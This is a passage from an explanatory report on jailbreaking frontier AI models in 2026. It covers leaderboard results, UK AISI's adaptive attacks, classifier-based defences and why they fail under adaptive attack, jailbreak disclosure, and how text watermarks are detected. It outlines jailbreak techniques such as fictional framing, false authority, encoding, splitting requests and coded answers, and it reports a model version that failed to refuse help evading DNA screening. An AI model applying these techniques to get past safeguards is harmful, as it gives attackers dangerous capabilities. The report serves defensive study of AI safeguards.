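However, attackers use the best jailbreak they have, not the average one. Zhu and colleagues also tested an automated attack that adjusts its wording to get past the safety classifiers but leaves the question itself unchanged. It reduced Opus 4.6's performance by about 2%. On three Claude models, between 92% and 100% of 25 harmful biology requests got past Anthropic's classifiers this way. The versions that evaded the classifiers best reduced performance no more than the others did.

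OpenAI found much the same with long hacking tasks. It spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks that take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely affected its performance. With blocking switched on, the jailbroken model at first solved 10.0% of the tasks, then none after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards against the attack. The 0% result applies to that one attack, which OpenAI's engineers had access to when they made the changes.

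These results suggest that the 40% loss in Anthropic's agentic experiment came more from the jailbreaks chosen than from agentic work in general. An attacker who jailbreaks a leading model in 2026 will probably get nearly all of its capability, so any protection must come from stopping the jailbreak.

### The price of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched on 29 July 2026, is the clearest comparison between companies, because Timm and colleagues tested the models with the same attacks. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some contain the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document with a missing chapter. Others change the request, for example by adding a false claim of authority or encoding the text. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

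Timm and colleagues sampled 1,000 combinations mostly at random. One experienced tester built another 500 from blocks that tend to work. There were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half were openly malicious.

Testing every combination on every request would have been too expensive, so each combination had to pass three rounds. It advanced if it worked on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. The remaining combinations were tested on all 72 requests, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal. The totals include jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

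| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

FAR.AI tested Gemini in the week of 29 June 2026 and the other three in the week of 13 July. For Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, so finding a jailbreak took little searching. The two searches found largely the same weak domains in each model, so the expert seems to have found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses.

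An automated judge made from a smaller OpenAI model rated whether each answer was harmful, relevant and detailed enough. FAR.AI's staff checked the judge against 600 answers they had labelled by hand. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If it missed the same share for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The counts in the table are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. But the judge didn't check whether the answers were correct, so some of those counted as successes may have been wrong.

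The dollar figures cover only the cost of running this search with FAR.AI's own software, and an attacker would first have to build or obtain something similar. *The Cognitive Revolution*, a podcast that interviewed FAR.AI's head Adam Gleave, describes the figures as API credits, the fees for using a model through a programming interface (The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*). If so, a model with higher fees would look somewhat harder to break than an equally weak model with lower fees.

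Unlike the $58, the $14,000 is a statistical lower bound, calculated from FAR.AI's search finding no working jailbreaks. A larger search that also found none would have produced a higher figure. Finding no successes in 1,000 random draws is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations. The test can't rule out that many working jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does show that they are rare enough for a cheap random search to miss, which can't be said of the other two models.

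FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less precise than the technical report on one point. It says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but that is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and those found at random mostly worked in only one. In the cyber domain alone, the cost was $24. The announcement is more careful about the two models that withstood the attacks, calling the result "not a certificate of safety".

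Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch models after a refusal. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 don't protect anyone from an attacker who switches to Grok, unless Grok is worse at the task. When several companies' models share a capability, the difficulty of misusing it depends on the model with the weakest safeguards.

### How UK AISI got through where FAR.AI found nothing

The GPT-5.6 system card reports several rounds of testing in which UK AISI attacked the model's safeguards and OpenAI tried to fix the weaknesses. In every round, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, including some that worked over the long tasks involved in finding and exploiting security flaws. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and seemed to preserve the model's performance on hacking benchmarks. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block these specific jailbreaks,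 but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

One reason for the difference is that FAR.AI used only static attacks. Its software sent a prepared message, sometimes with a prepared follow-up, and recorded the answer, but never changed an attack in response to a refusal. Gleave told *The Cognitive Revolution* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't run the hardest possible test. UK AISI's attacks were adaptive, because its experts could look at why an attempt had failed and try something else.

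*aiXamine* (2026), a benchmark published in August, gives an idea of how much this can matter. It scores models out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, and one of its tests, PAIR, is adaptive. The models it tests are older than those on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

| Model | Direct jailbreaks | Ciphers | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
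| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

Grok 4.1 did not do much worse than Claude against the direct jailbreaks, but it did 58 points worse against the adaptive attack. A model may do well on a fixed list of jailbreaks because it is robust, or only because its developer has seen the list.

OpenAI also gave UK AISI's testers information that no ordinary attacker gets: the exact wording of the policy that its monitoring system enforces, the written reasoning of the model that applies the policy, and the classifiers' verdict on each attempt in real time. A public detector gives the same kind of advantage to someone removing a watermark. The system card doesn't separate the effect of this access from that of the institute's skill, so "within hours" is a poor estimate of how long a criminal would need.

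Finally, the two groups attacked slightly different versions of the product. The institute ran its rounds before launch, on versions that OpenAI kept changing. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after the system card came out, and by then OpenAI had dealt with the jailbreaks that UK AISI and four private testing companies had reported.

The fixes can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI kept finding new jailbreaks after each round. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, produced a similar pair of results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported in May 2026 that the institute had found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak. Most likely, the best safeguards of mid-2026 stopped ready-made jailbreaks but not well-informed experts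 who could keep trying. OpenAI accepts in its system card that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and describes its goal as making them take considerable time and effort to find.

The same is probably true of Anthropic. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. But it didn't test adaptive attacks like the automated one in Zhu and colleagues' study, which got past the classifiers on three earlier Claude models. FAR.AI's results therefore don't show how the newer models would do against that attack.

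### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI eventually jailbreaks every system it tests, so it measures progress by how long this takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first and over seven hours on the second. People often quote this 40-fold rise as evidence that safeguards are improving.

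It is good evidence for that, but from only two models. The two times are also hard to compare, because the expert used an already public jailbreak on the first model, while the second required a new one. Inventing that attack took seven hours, but once somebody publishes it, the next person may need only minutes, at least until the company blocks it. On the other hand, these were some of the most experienced jailbreakers in the world, and UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

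The increase doesn't apply to everything a model might be asked. Xander Davies, who works on these tests at UK AISI, gave rough figures in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, which mentions GPT-5, released in August 2025, as recent work. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about ten minutes to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and about five hours.

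A company can correctly report that its new model resisted weeks of expert attack on the same day that people post screenshots of its vile output. Davies attributes this to companies building their strongest protection for a narrow set of requests, which doesn't include requests for insulting poems. This uneven protection explains much of the confusion about jailbreaks.

Biology got that protection first partly because harmful requests are easier to tell apart from legitimate ones there. UK AISI points out that a category with few innocent uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate customers. Cybersecurity is harder because professional security testers and attackers ask many of the same questions. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, on examples chosen to be difficult, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones, so it missed nearly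 four times as large a share in cyber.

Grok shows the same pattern. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model was as weak as the old one or weaker. The automated judge missed about a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, more than in any other domain, so the zero may slightly overstate Grok 4.5's resistance, though the same judge had found the ten in Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI was evidently able to improve its safeguards between versions, but for whatever reason the improvement reached only biology.

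These improvements owe little to models becoming more capable. UK AISI compared models' GPQA scores with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). A more capable model may even be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it can't. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the work companies put into building and testing them. Davies is cautious about the progress so far, and expects attackers to respond to each improvement with more sophisticated methods.

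### The best open-weight models

*aiXamine* ranks two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba at the top. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B have overall scores of 99.5 and 99.2, ahead of Claude-4.5 at 98.5 and every other hosted model in the test. They also scored 99 and 98 against the adaptive attack that Gemini 3 did badly against.

They may not be the safest models available. Earlier Qwen models did badly in the 2025 study that turned harmful requests into verse. The newer ones may have improved enough to explain the difference, or the two tests may measure different weaknesses. Not all open models do well on *aiXamine*. DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, scored 11 against the adaptive attack.

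These scores measure how a model responds to prompts. They are nearly irrelevant for someone willing to alter a downloaded model, who can strip out its refusals and filters instead. UK AISI adds that the developer can't repair a copy it no longer controls. In the institute's tests, experts broke open-weight models about as quickly as the less well defended hosted ones.

In FAR.AI's own study, Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the leading open-weight models of 2026, to write hundreds of candidate harmful requests and sample answers to them. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because proprietary models often refused.

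### The models of late 2026

FAR.AI's figures are from July, and the leading companies have since replaced most of the models tested. The test didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Their predecessors' scores aren't a reliable guide to how they would do, because safeguards can get worse as well as better between versions.

In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks, based on its own tests and those of outside testers. According to OpenAI's account of preparing the release, the company put more work into Astra's own refusals, after concentrating on the systems around the model for GPT-5.6.

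GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. In the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and says that it adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests in response. Thezvi thinks this partly made up for the loss.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes one such weakness in more detail. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received several versions of the model from OpenAI in late October. One of its tests asks for help evading the screening meant to keep dangerous DNA from people who might misuse it. With the biological safety classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused in the same situation. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new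 version that refused every request.

The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so the public was never exposed to this fault. SecureBio was testing refusals, not jailbreaks, but the result matters for jailbreaks too, because an attacker who got past the early version's classifiers would have met little resistance from the model itself. A test of the complete product wouldn't have revealed that one of its layers was barely working.

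Attackers also stand to gain more from a successful jailbreak than they did in July. In December 2026 UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, without the public version's guardrails against cyberattacks, on a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and had expected to last the year. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which UK AISI had repeatedly jailbroken before its launch, failed on every attempt. A jailbreak of GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be considerably more serious than the GPT-5.6 Sol jailbreaks, even if it were no broader and no easier to find.

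## Which defences against jailbreaks work, and what do they cost?

The best-documented defence is to add safety classifiers to a model that has been trained to refuse harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's 2026 version adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses about one harmless request in 2,000. It makes universal jailbreaks much harder to find, though the most skilled attackers still get past similar systems.

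### One request, several checks

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot how to purify a restricted chemical. In a fully layered system, an input classifier reads the message before the model answers. It can block a plain request, or one whose disguise resembles its training examples. It is weaker when the customer splits the request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers beat an earlier Anthropic system this way.

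If the message gets through, the model itself may refuse. Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer and stops most plainly worded requests, but it does much worse with unusual formats and long conversations.

A model that reasons before it answers can also check the request against the developer's rules. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 attacks on ten models. On average, 16.8% of attempts worked on o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, compared with 59.2% on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xu and colleagues think the reasoning is one cause of the improvement, but they can't isolate its effect because OpenAI also filtered o1-mini's training data and had outsiders attack its models. One multi-turn attack still worked on o1-mini in 53% of attempts.

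A probe is a tiny classifier that uses numbers from the model's internal activity, already computed as it writes, to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Their own probe caught nearly as many jailbreaks as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions.

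An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. It should catch a plain description of how to purify the chemical, however innocently the customer asked. But it may miss an answer in code, for example if the customer has told the model to call the chemical a food flavouring.

The last checks concern the customer. A provider can look for accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, then investigate or ban them. This catches people whose individual requests each look like an accident, but often only after some answers have gone out, and a banned customer can try to open another account. With verified access, the provider confirms who a security tester or biologist is, then relaxes restrictions for them. This helps with questions that professionals and criminals ask in the same words, which no classifier can tell apart. It fails if a verified customer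 is dishonest or loses control of the account.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

A classifier needs thousands of examples of what to block, but real conversations about building chemical weapons are scarce. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic therefore generated the examples from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. The rules describe classes of harmless content, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and harmful content, such as acquiring restricted chemicals.

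A language model without refusal training writes requests that cover all the classes, then writes harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers also give a model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and have it generate new attacks. They add ordinary harmless requests from contractors so that the classifier learns to let such requests through. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate a new set of examples.

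The output classifier has to assess an answer before it is complete, so it is trained to predict from the text so far, at every point in an answer, whether the full answer will be harmful. Once its estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding faults. They invited 405 of 800 applicants and told them how the system worked. Of those invited, about 183 actively took part. The reward was up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give.

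The testers submitted 113 reports over more than 3,000 hours. No report contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. In the best reports, testers mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording the question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points through length. One apparent success came from a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

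The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so the test proved little about a system that people could actually use.

Willison objected that the contest counted only universal jailbreaks, although a jailbreak that answers only some of the questions also reveals a gap in the defence. This is a fair criticism, because testers did extract some harmful information. The researchers say they required universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. An attacker with a 60% chance at each of ten steps would get them all right about 0.6% of the time (0.6^10). This assumes that the steps are equally difficult and unrelated, and that the attacker can't find the missing ones elsewhere. But a partial jailbreak is enough for a crime that needs only one answer.

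To make their classifiers usable, Sharma and colleagues wrote more rules about harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, as described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They tested this version on thousands of machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the attempts worked with refusal training alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added.

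The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which wasn't statistically significant. But Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise for questions about chemistry, so the classifiers can be a nuisance for people who work in that field even though the average rise is small.

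In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the system. None of the 339 participants got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. The contest was easier than a real attack because participants could see from a grading program whether each answer was good enough, which a criminal would have to find out in a laboratory, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

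### The 2026 successor

The 2025 design checked questions and answers separately, so a coded answer could seem harmless when classified without the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with one that reads each answer together with the conversation before it. The new classifier detected more attacks but cost 50% more to run.

Checking in two stages reduced the compute required. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because each one triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

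In the final version the cheap stage is a probe. Training it raised an awkward problem. Two answers can begin with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns dangerous, and ordinary training would push the probe to call those shared sentences 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore made the training count most at the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't set it off. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines two scores:

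final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers had testers attack each design and counted a serious weakness when an attack got answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Cost of the classifiers (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
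| Answer read with its question | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is large and clear, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final design. If that design were as weak as the 2025 one, they would have been expected to find about 3.7, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The bounty terms and questions also changed between rounds. The final design is probably more secure, but these results are weak evidence of how much.

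Anthropic says the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% in the earlier paper to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. Both drops are less than 0.4 percentage points, so few customers will notice the change.

None of the testers found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty used automated tools and considerable effort to find some for the two-stage design without the probe. Zhu and colleagues' automated attack also got past the classifiers on three Claude models.

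### How much each extra layer adds

Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of the prompts from their bug bounty against the same model with more and more protection. About 16% of attempts produced a harmful answer when the model had no safeguards at all, probably because testers had often changed the question beyond recognition. Refusal training cut this to 14%, an input classifier to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. As a product:

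0.16 × 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.25 ≈ 0.005

Each number after the first is the share of the remaining attacks that a layer let through. Refusal training stopped very few of these attacks because the attackers had set out to beat it.

It is tempting to predict such a product from how well each layer works alone. Take three layers that each stop 90% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, an attack gets through all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of attacks use a disguise that fools every layer, and that each layer also misses about 5.3% of the other attacks at random. Each layer on its own still stops 90%. Together they let through

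0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.0%

which is 50 times as many. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would hardly change the figure. An attacker who discovers the disguise will also stop using anything else, and then the success rate is 100%.

Real classifiers miss some of the same attacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) measured three output classifiers that individually cut successful attacks by 67.0%, 70.8% and 67.2%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the three together would have left about 3% of the successful attacks. They left 13.3%, and adding a fourth classifier only reduced that to 12.4%. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over several attacks and two models, but shared weaknesses would produce this pattern.

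It is therefore worth combining safeguards that work in different ways. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and a separate classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than two separate classifiers did. Adding the probe, which needs almost no extra compute, improved the separate classifier more than adding a second separate classifier did.

### Choosing a combination

Xu and colleagues tested five defences, one at a time, on two small open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table below shows the average share of previously successful attacks that each defence stopped, calculated from their results for 13 attacks. The last two columns show the results for one attack spread over several turns and the delay each defence added.

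| Defence | Mistral | Llama 3 | Multi-turn attack (Mistral / Llama 3) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 31% | 91% | 15% / 62% | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard, an input classifier | 69% | 58% | 21% / 52% | 0.8 s |
| Hidden State Guard, a check on internal activity | 88% | 92% | 32% / 46% | 3.2 s |
| Aligner, which rewrites answers | 45% | 39% | 65% / 2% | 29.7 s |
| Circuit Breakers, extra safety training | 71% | 77% | 63% / 24% | 0.2 s |

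The check on internal activity did best overall, but it stopped fewer than half of the multi-turn attacks and was weak against requests in other languages. How well the safety reminder worked depended heavily on the model, presumably because it only works if the model already tends to follow safety instructions. Rewriting every answer was slow and not very effective.

Luo and Han went on to combine defences. They tested 15 defences against 19 attacks on older models, selected three combinations for different needs, and then checked these on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The last column is based on 250 harmless questions that look risky. Neither model refused any of them without the added defences.

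| Combination | Fewer successful attacks: older models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Delay | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input classifiers, a reminder, three output classifiers | 97.4% | 100% | 96.3% | 2.16 s | 7.6–8.0% |
| Two input and two output classifiers | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% | 0.48 s | 7.2–8.0% |
| Two input classifiers, a lighter pair | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% | none | 1.2% |

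On GPT-5.4-mini, moving from the lightest combination to the heaviest stopped the remaining tenth of the attacks but raised the number of wrongly refused questions from 3 to 19. The middle combination wrongly refused about as many questions as the heaviest, so its main advantage is speed. These refusal rates are far higher than Anthropic's 0.05%, but the test questions were chosen to cause mistakes, and most of what people ask a chatbot is not borderline.

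Answers to ordinary questions also got worse. On the models that Luo and Han used to select the combinations, a quality score fell by 7.8% to 9.6%. On the two newer models, the heaviest combination barely changed the score, but the lightest lowered it by 6.3% on one and 10.1% on the other.

All the attacks in this comparison were single messages, which Luo and Han chose because they succeeded against unprotected models. They left out the strongest commercial models because almost none of the attacks worked on them. The figures are a reasonable guide to how well the defences stop people who copy a jailbreak from the internet.

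### Why defences pass fixed tests and then fail

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

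They used a general method in which a program or a person proposes attacks, tries them on the defended model, changes the ones that came closest to working, and tries again. They ran this loop with several kinds of software and with more than 500 people in an online competition.

| Type of defence | What it does | Results under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Repeats or marks the trusted instructions | Two defences went from as low as 1% on fixed tests to over 95% |
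| Training | Teaches the model to resist known attacks | One went from 2% to 96%, and Circuit Breakers reached 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate classifier to spot attacks | Over 90% for three filters, 71% for a fourth |
| Secret checks | Runs a hidden test for tampered input | One reached 76%, and 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The two kinds of test can give very different results. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Circuit Breakers stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues, drawing on the same collection of harmful requests, defeated it every time.

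This is partly because developers often train a defence on some old jailbreaks and test it on others much like them, so a good score mostly shows that the defence works against familiar attacks. A defence can also score well on average over a fixed set of old attacks and still fail in use, because an attacker needs only one that works.

Automated adaptive testing can also miss successful attacks. In the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the search software succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded 100% of the time. A developer can use such tests to show that serious attempts to break a defence have failed so far, but not to prove that it is secure.

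The 90% figure isn't an estimate for today's commercial chatbots. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and they gave their software the filters' confidence scores, which a provider doesn't need to reveal. Most of the filters were much smaller models than the ones Anthropic uses. Many of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection, where an attacker can succeed with an instruction that is harmless in itself.

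Stacking defences helps less than one might hope against this kind of attacker. Nasr and colleagues still got through several filters combined. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate against their own layered system from 0% to 71% of harmful requests by designing the attack for its layers. They advise providers to make all refusals look alike so that an attacker can't tell which layer to work on next, though this also keeps honest customers from knowing which layer refused them.

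Deployed systems have the same problem. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the institute automated the search for universal jailbreaks against classifiers in use at Anthropic and OpenAI. It recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests. The institute used accounts that OpenAI had exempted from bans, and so many flagged requests would probably have got an ordinary account banned. The strongest argument for account monitoring is that an attacker can keep testing prompts without limit against a classifier that judges each message separately, while a ban stops the testing, at least until the attacker finds another account.

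### Reporting and repairing jailbreaks

Developers can only fix the jailbreaks they know about. UK AISI shared its results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publishing them, and both companies developed countermeasures. Researchers without the backing of a government institute find it harder to disclose jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave both have an interest in the matter, because Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers.

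Their first complaint is that many companies provide nowhere to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI gives an email address instead. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and reports receiving only an automated reply.

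OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part. Anthropic's terms forbid discussing even repaired jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's terms cover all prompts and findings. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others. The companies also grade the reports themselves, by criteria they don't publish, and have an obvious reason to grade them as minor.

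Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google relies on the feedback buttons in its products because it thinks fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. UK AISI's testing gives this view some support, since it kept finding new jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after each round of repairs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried the buttons, and found no way to describe a method and no promise that anyone would act on it. Even if repairs take years, that is a poor reason to make jailbreaks hard to report.

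Some secrecy is necessary, since a working jailbreak published before the repair could help a criminal. People mostly disagree about how long the secrecy should last. Researchers who find ordinary software flaws have traditionally waited a few months before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for jailbreaks. Researchers would keep the prompts and the harmful answers secret, but they could tell governments and other affected companies immediately, and describe the finding in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want published grading criteria and, later, an independent body to receive reports and coordinate repairs.

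Anthropic already runs something close to this for cybersecurity. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other companies about it, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. It set up the programme after the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber abilities, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this pressure explains why Anthropic's rules for biological and chemical jailbreaks are so much stricter.

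People can also report jailbreaks through an independent route, though it is still at an early stage. The CERT Coordination Center, which published the two jailbreaks of April 2025, has coordinated repairs of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models into the same process. The tool can deliver a report to every affected company, but the companies decide whether to respond.

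## How does an invisible watermark work, and how much alteration does it survive?

The detector for an invisible watermark scores how closely the content matches the hidden pattern and reports a watermark if the score passes a threshold. In Google's own tests, its image watermark survived almost every ordinary edit. Text watermarks are much weaker, and OpenAI's becomes undetectable in most passages once someone replaces a quarter of the words.

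### Hiding a pattern in the choice of words

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, according to The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* Software then picks one token partly at random, which makes it possible to add a watermark.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the simplest method in 2023. This explanation treats every token as a whole word for simplicity. Before each word, the software combines the secret key with the previous word to split the vocabulary into two halves, green and red. The split looks random and changes from word to word. The software makes the green words slightly more probable, so when a green word and a red word fit about equally well, the model usually writes the green one. If only one word fits, the model writes it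 whatever its colour.

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It recreates the split at each word and counts the green ones. Someone writing without the key uses green words about half the time, by chance. For a text of *T* words, of which *G* are green, the test is

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

The numerator is the number of green words beyond the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, roughly how far the count usually differs from the expected number by luck. If a text of 200 words contains 130 green ones, when 100 are expected, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7.07, so z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Roughly one in 100,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

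A watermark is harder to detect in a short text. If 65 of 100 words are green, the proportion is the same but z is only 3, and about one in 740 unmarked texts would reach that score by chance. This is why Anthropic promises a watermark only in texts longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

The formula also assumes that each word's colour is independent of the others. A song that repeats its chorus repeats the same colours, so it can get a high score by accident unless the detector counts each repeated pair of words only once.

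Commercial systems use more elaborate versions. Google's SynthID-Text draws several candidate words using the model's normal probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament between them in which the key helps decide the winners. Claude's text watermark is based on the same method. TRT World's *Google unveils 'watermark' to flag AI content* reports that Google made SynthID-Text open source in October 2024. Before that, Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that the watermark made no difference to satisfaction, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

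A provider could instead look for text that its model would have been likely to write, without using a watermark. Goedecke (2026) explains in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that this works badly because people sometimes write like Claude by accident. They are far less likely to reproduce a watermark's secret pattern that way. Running every model over every text would also be very expensive.

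### How much editing a text watermark survives

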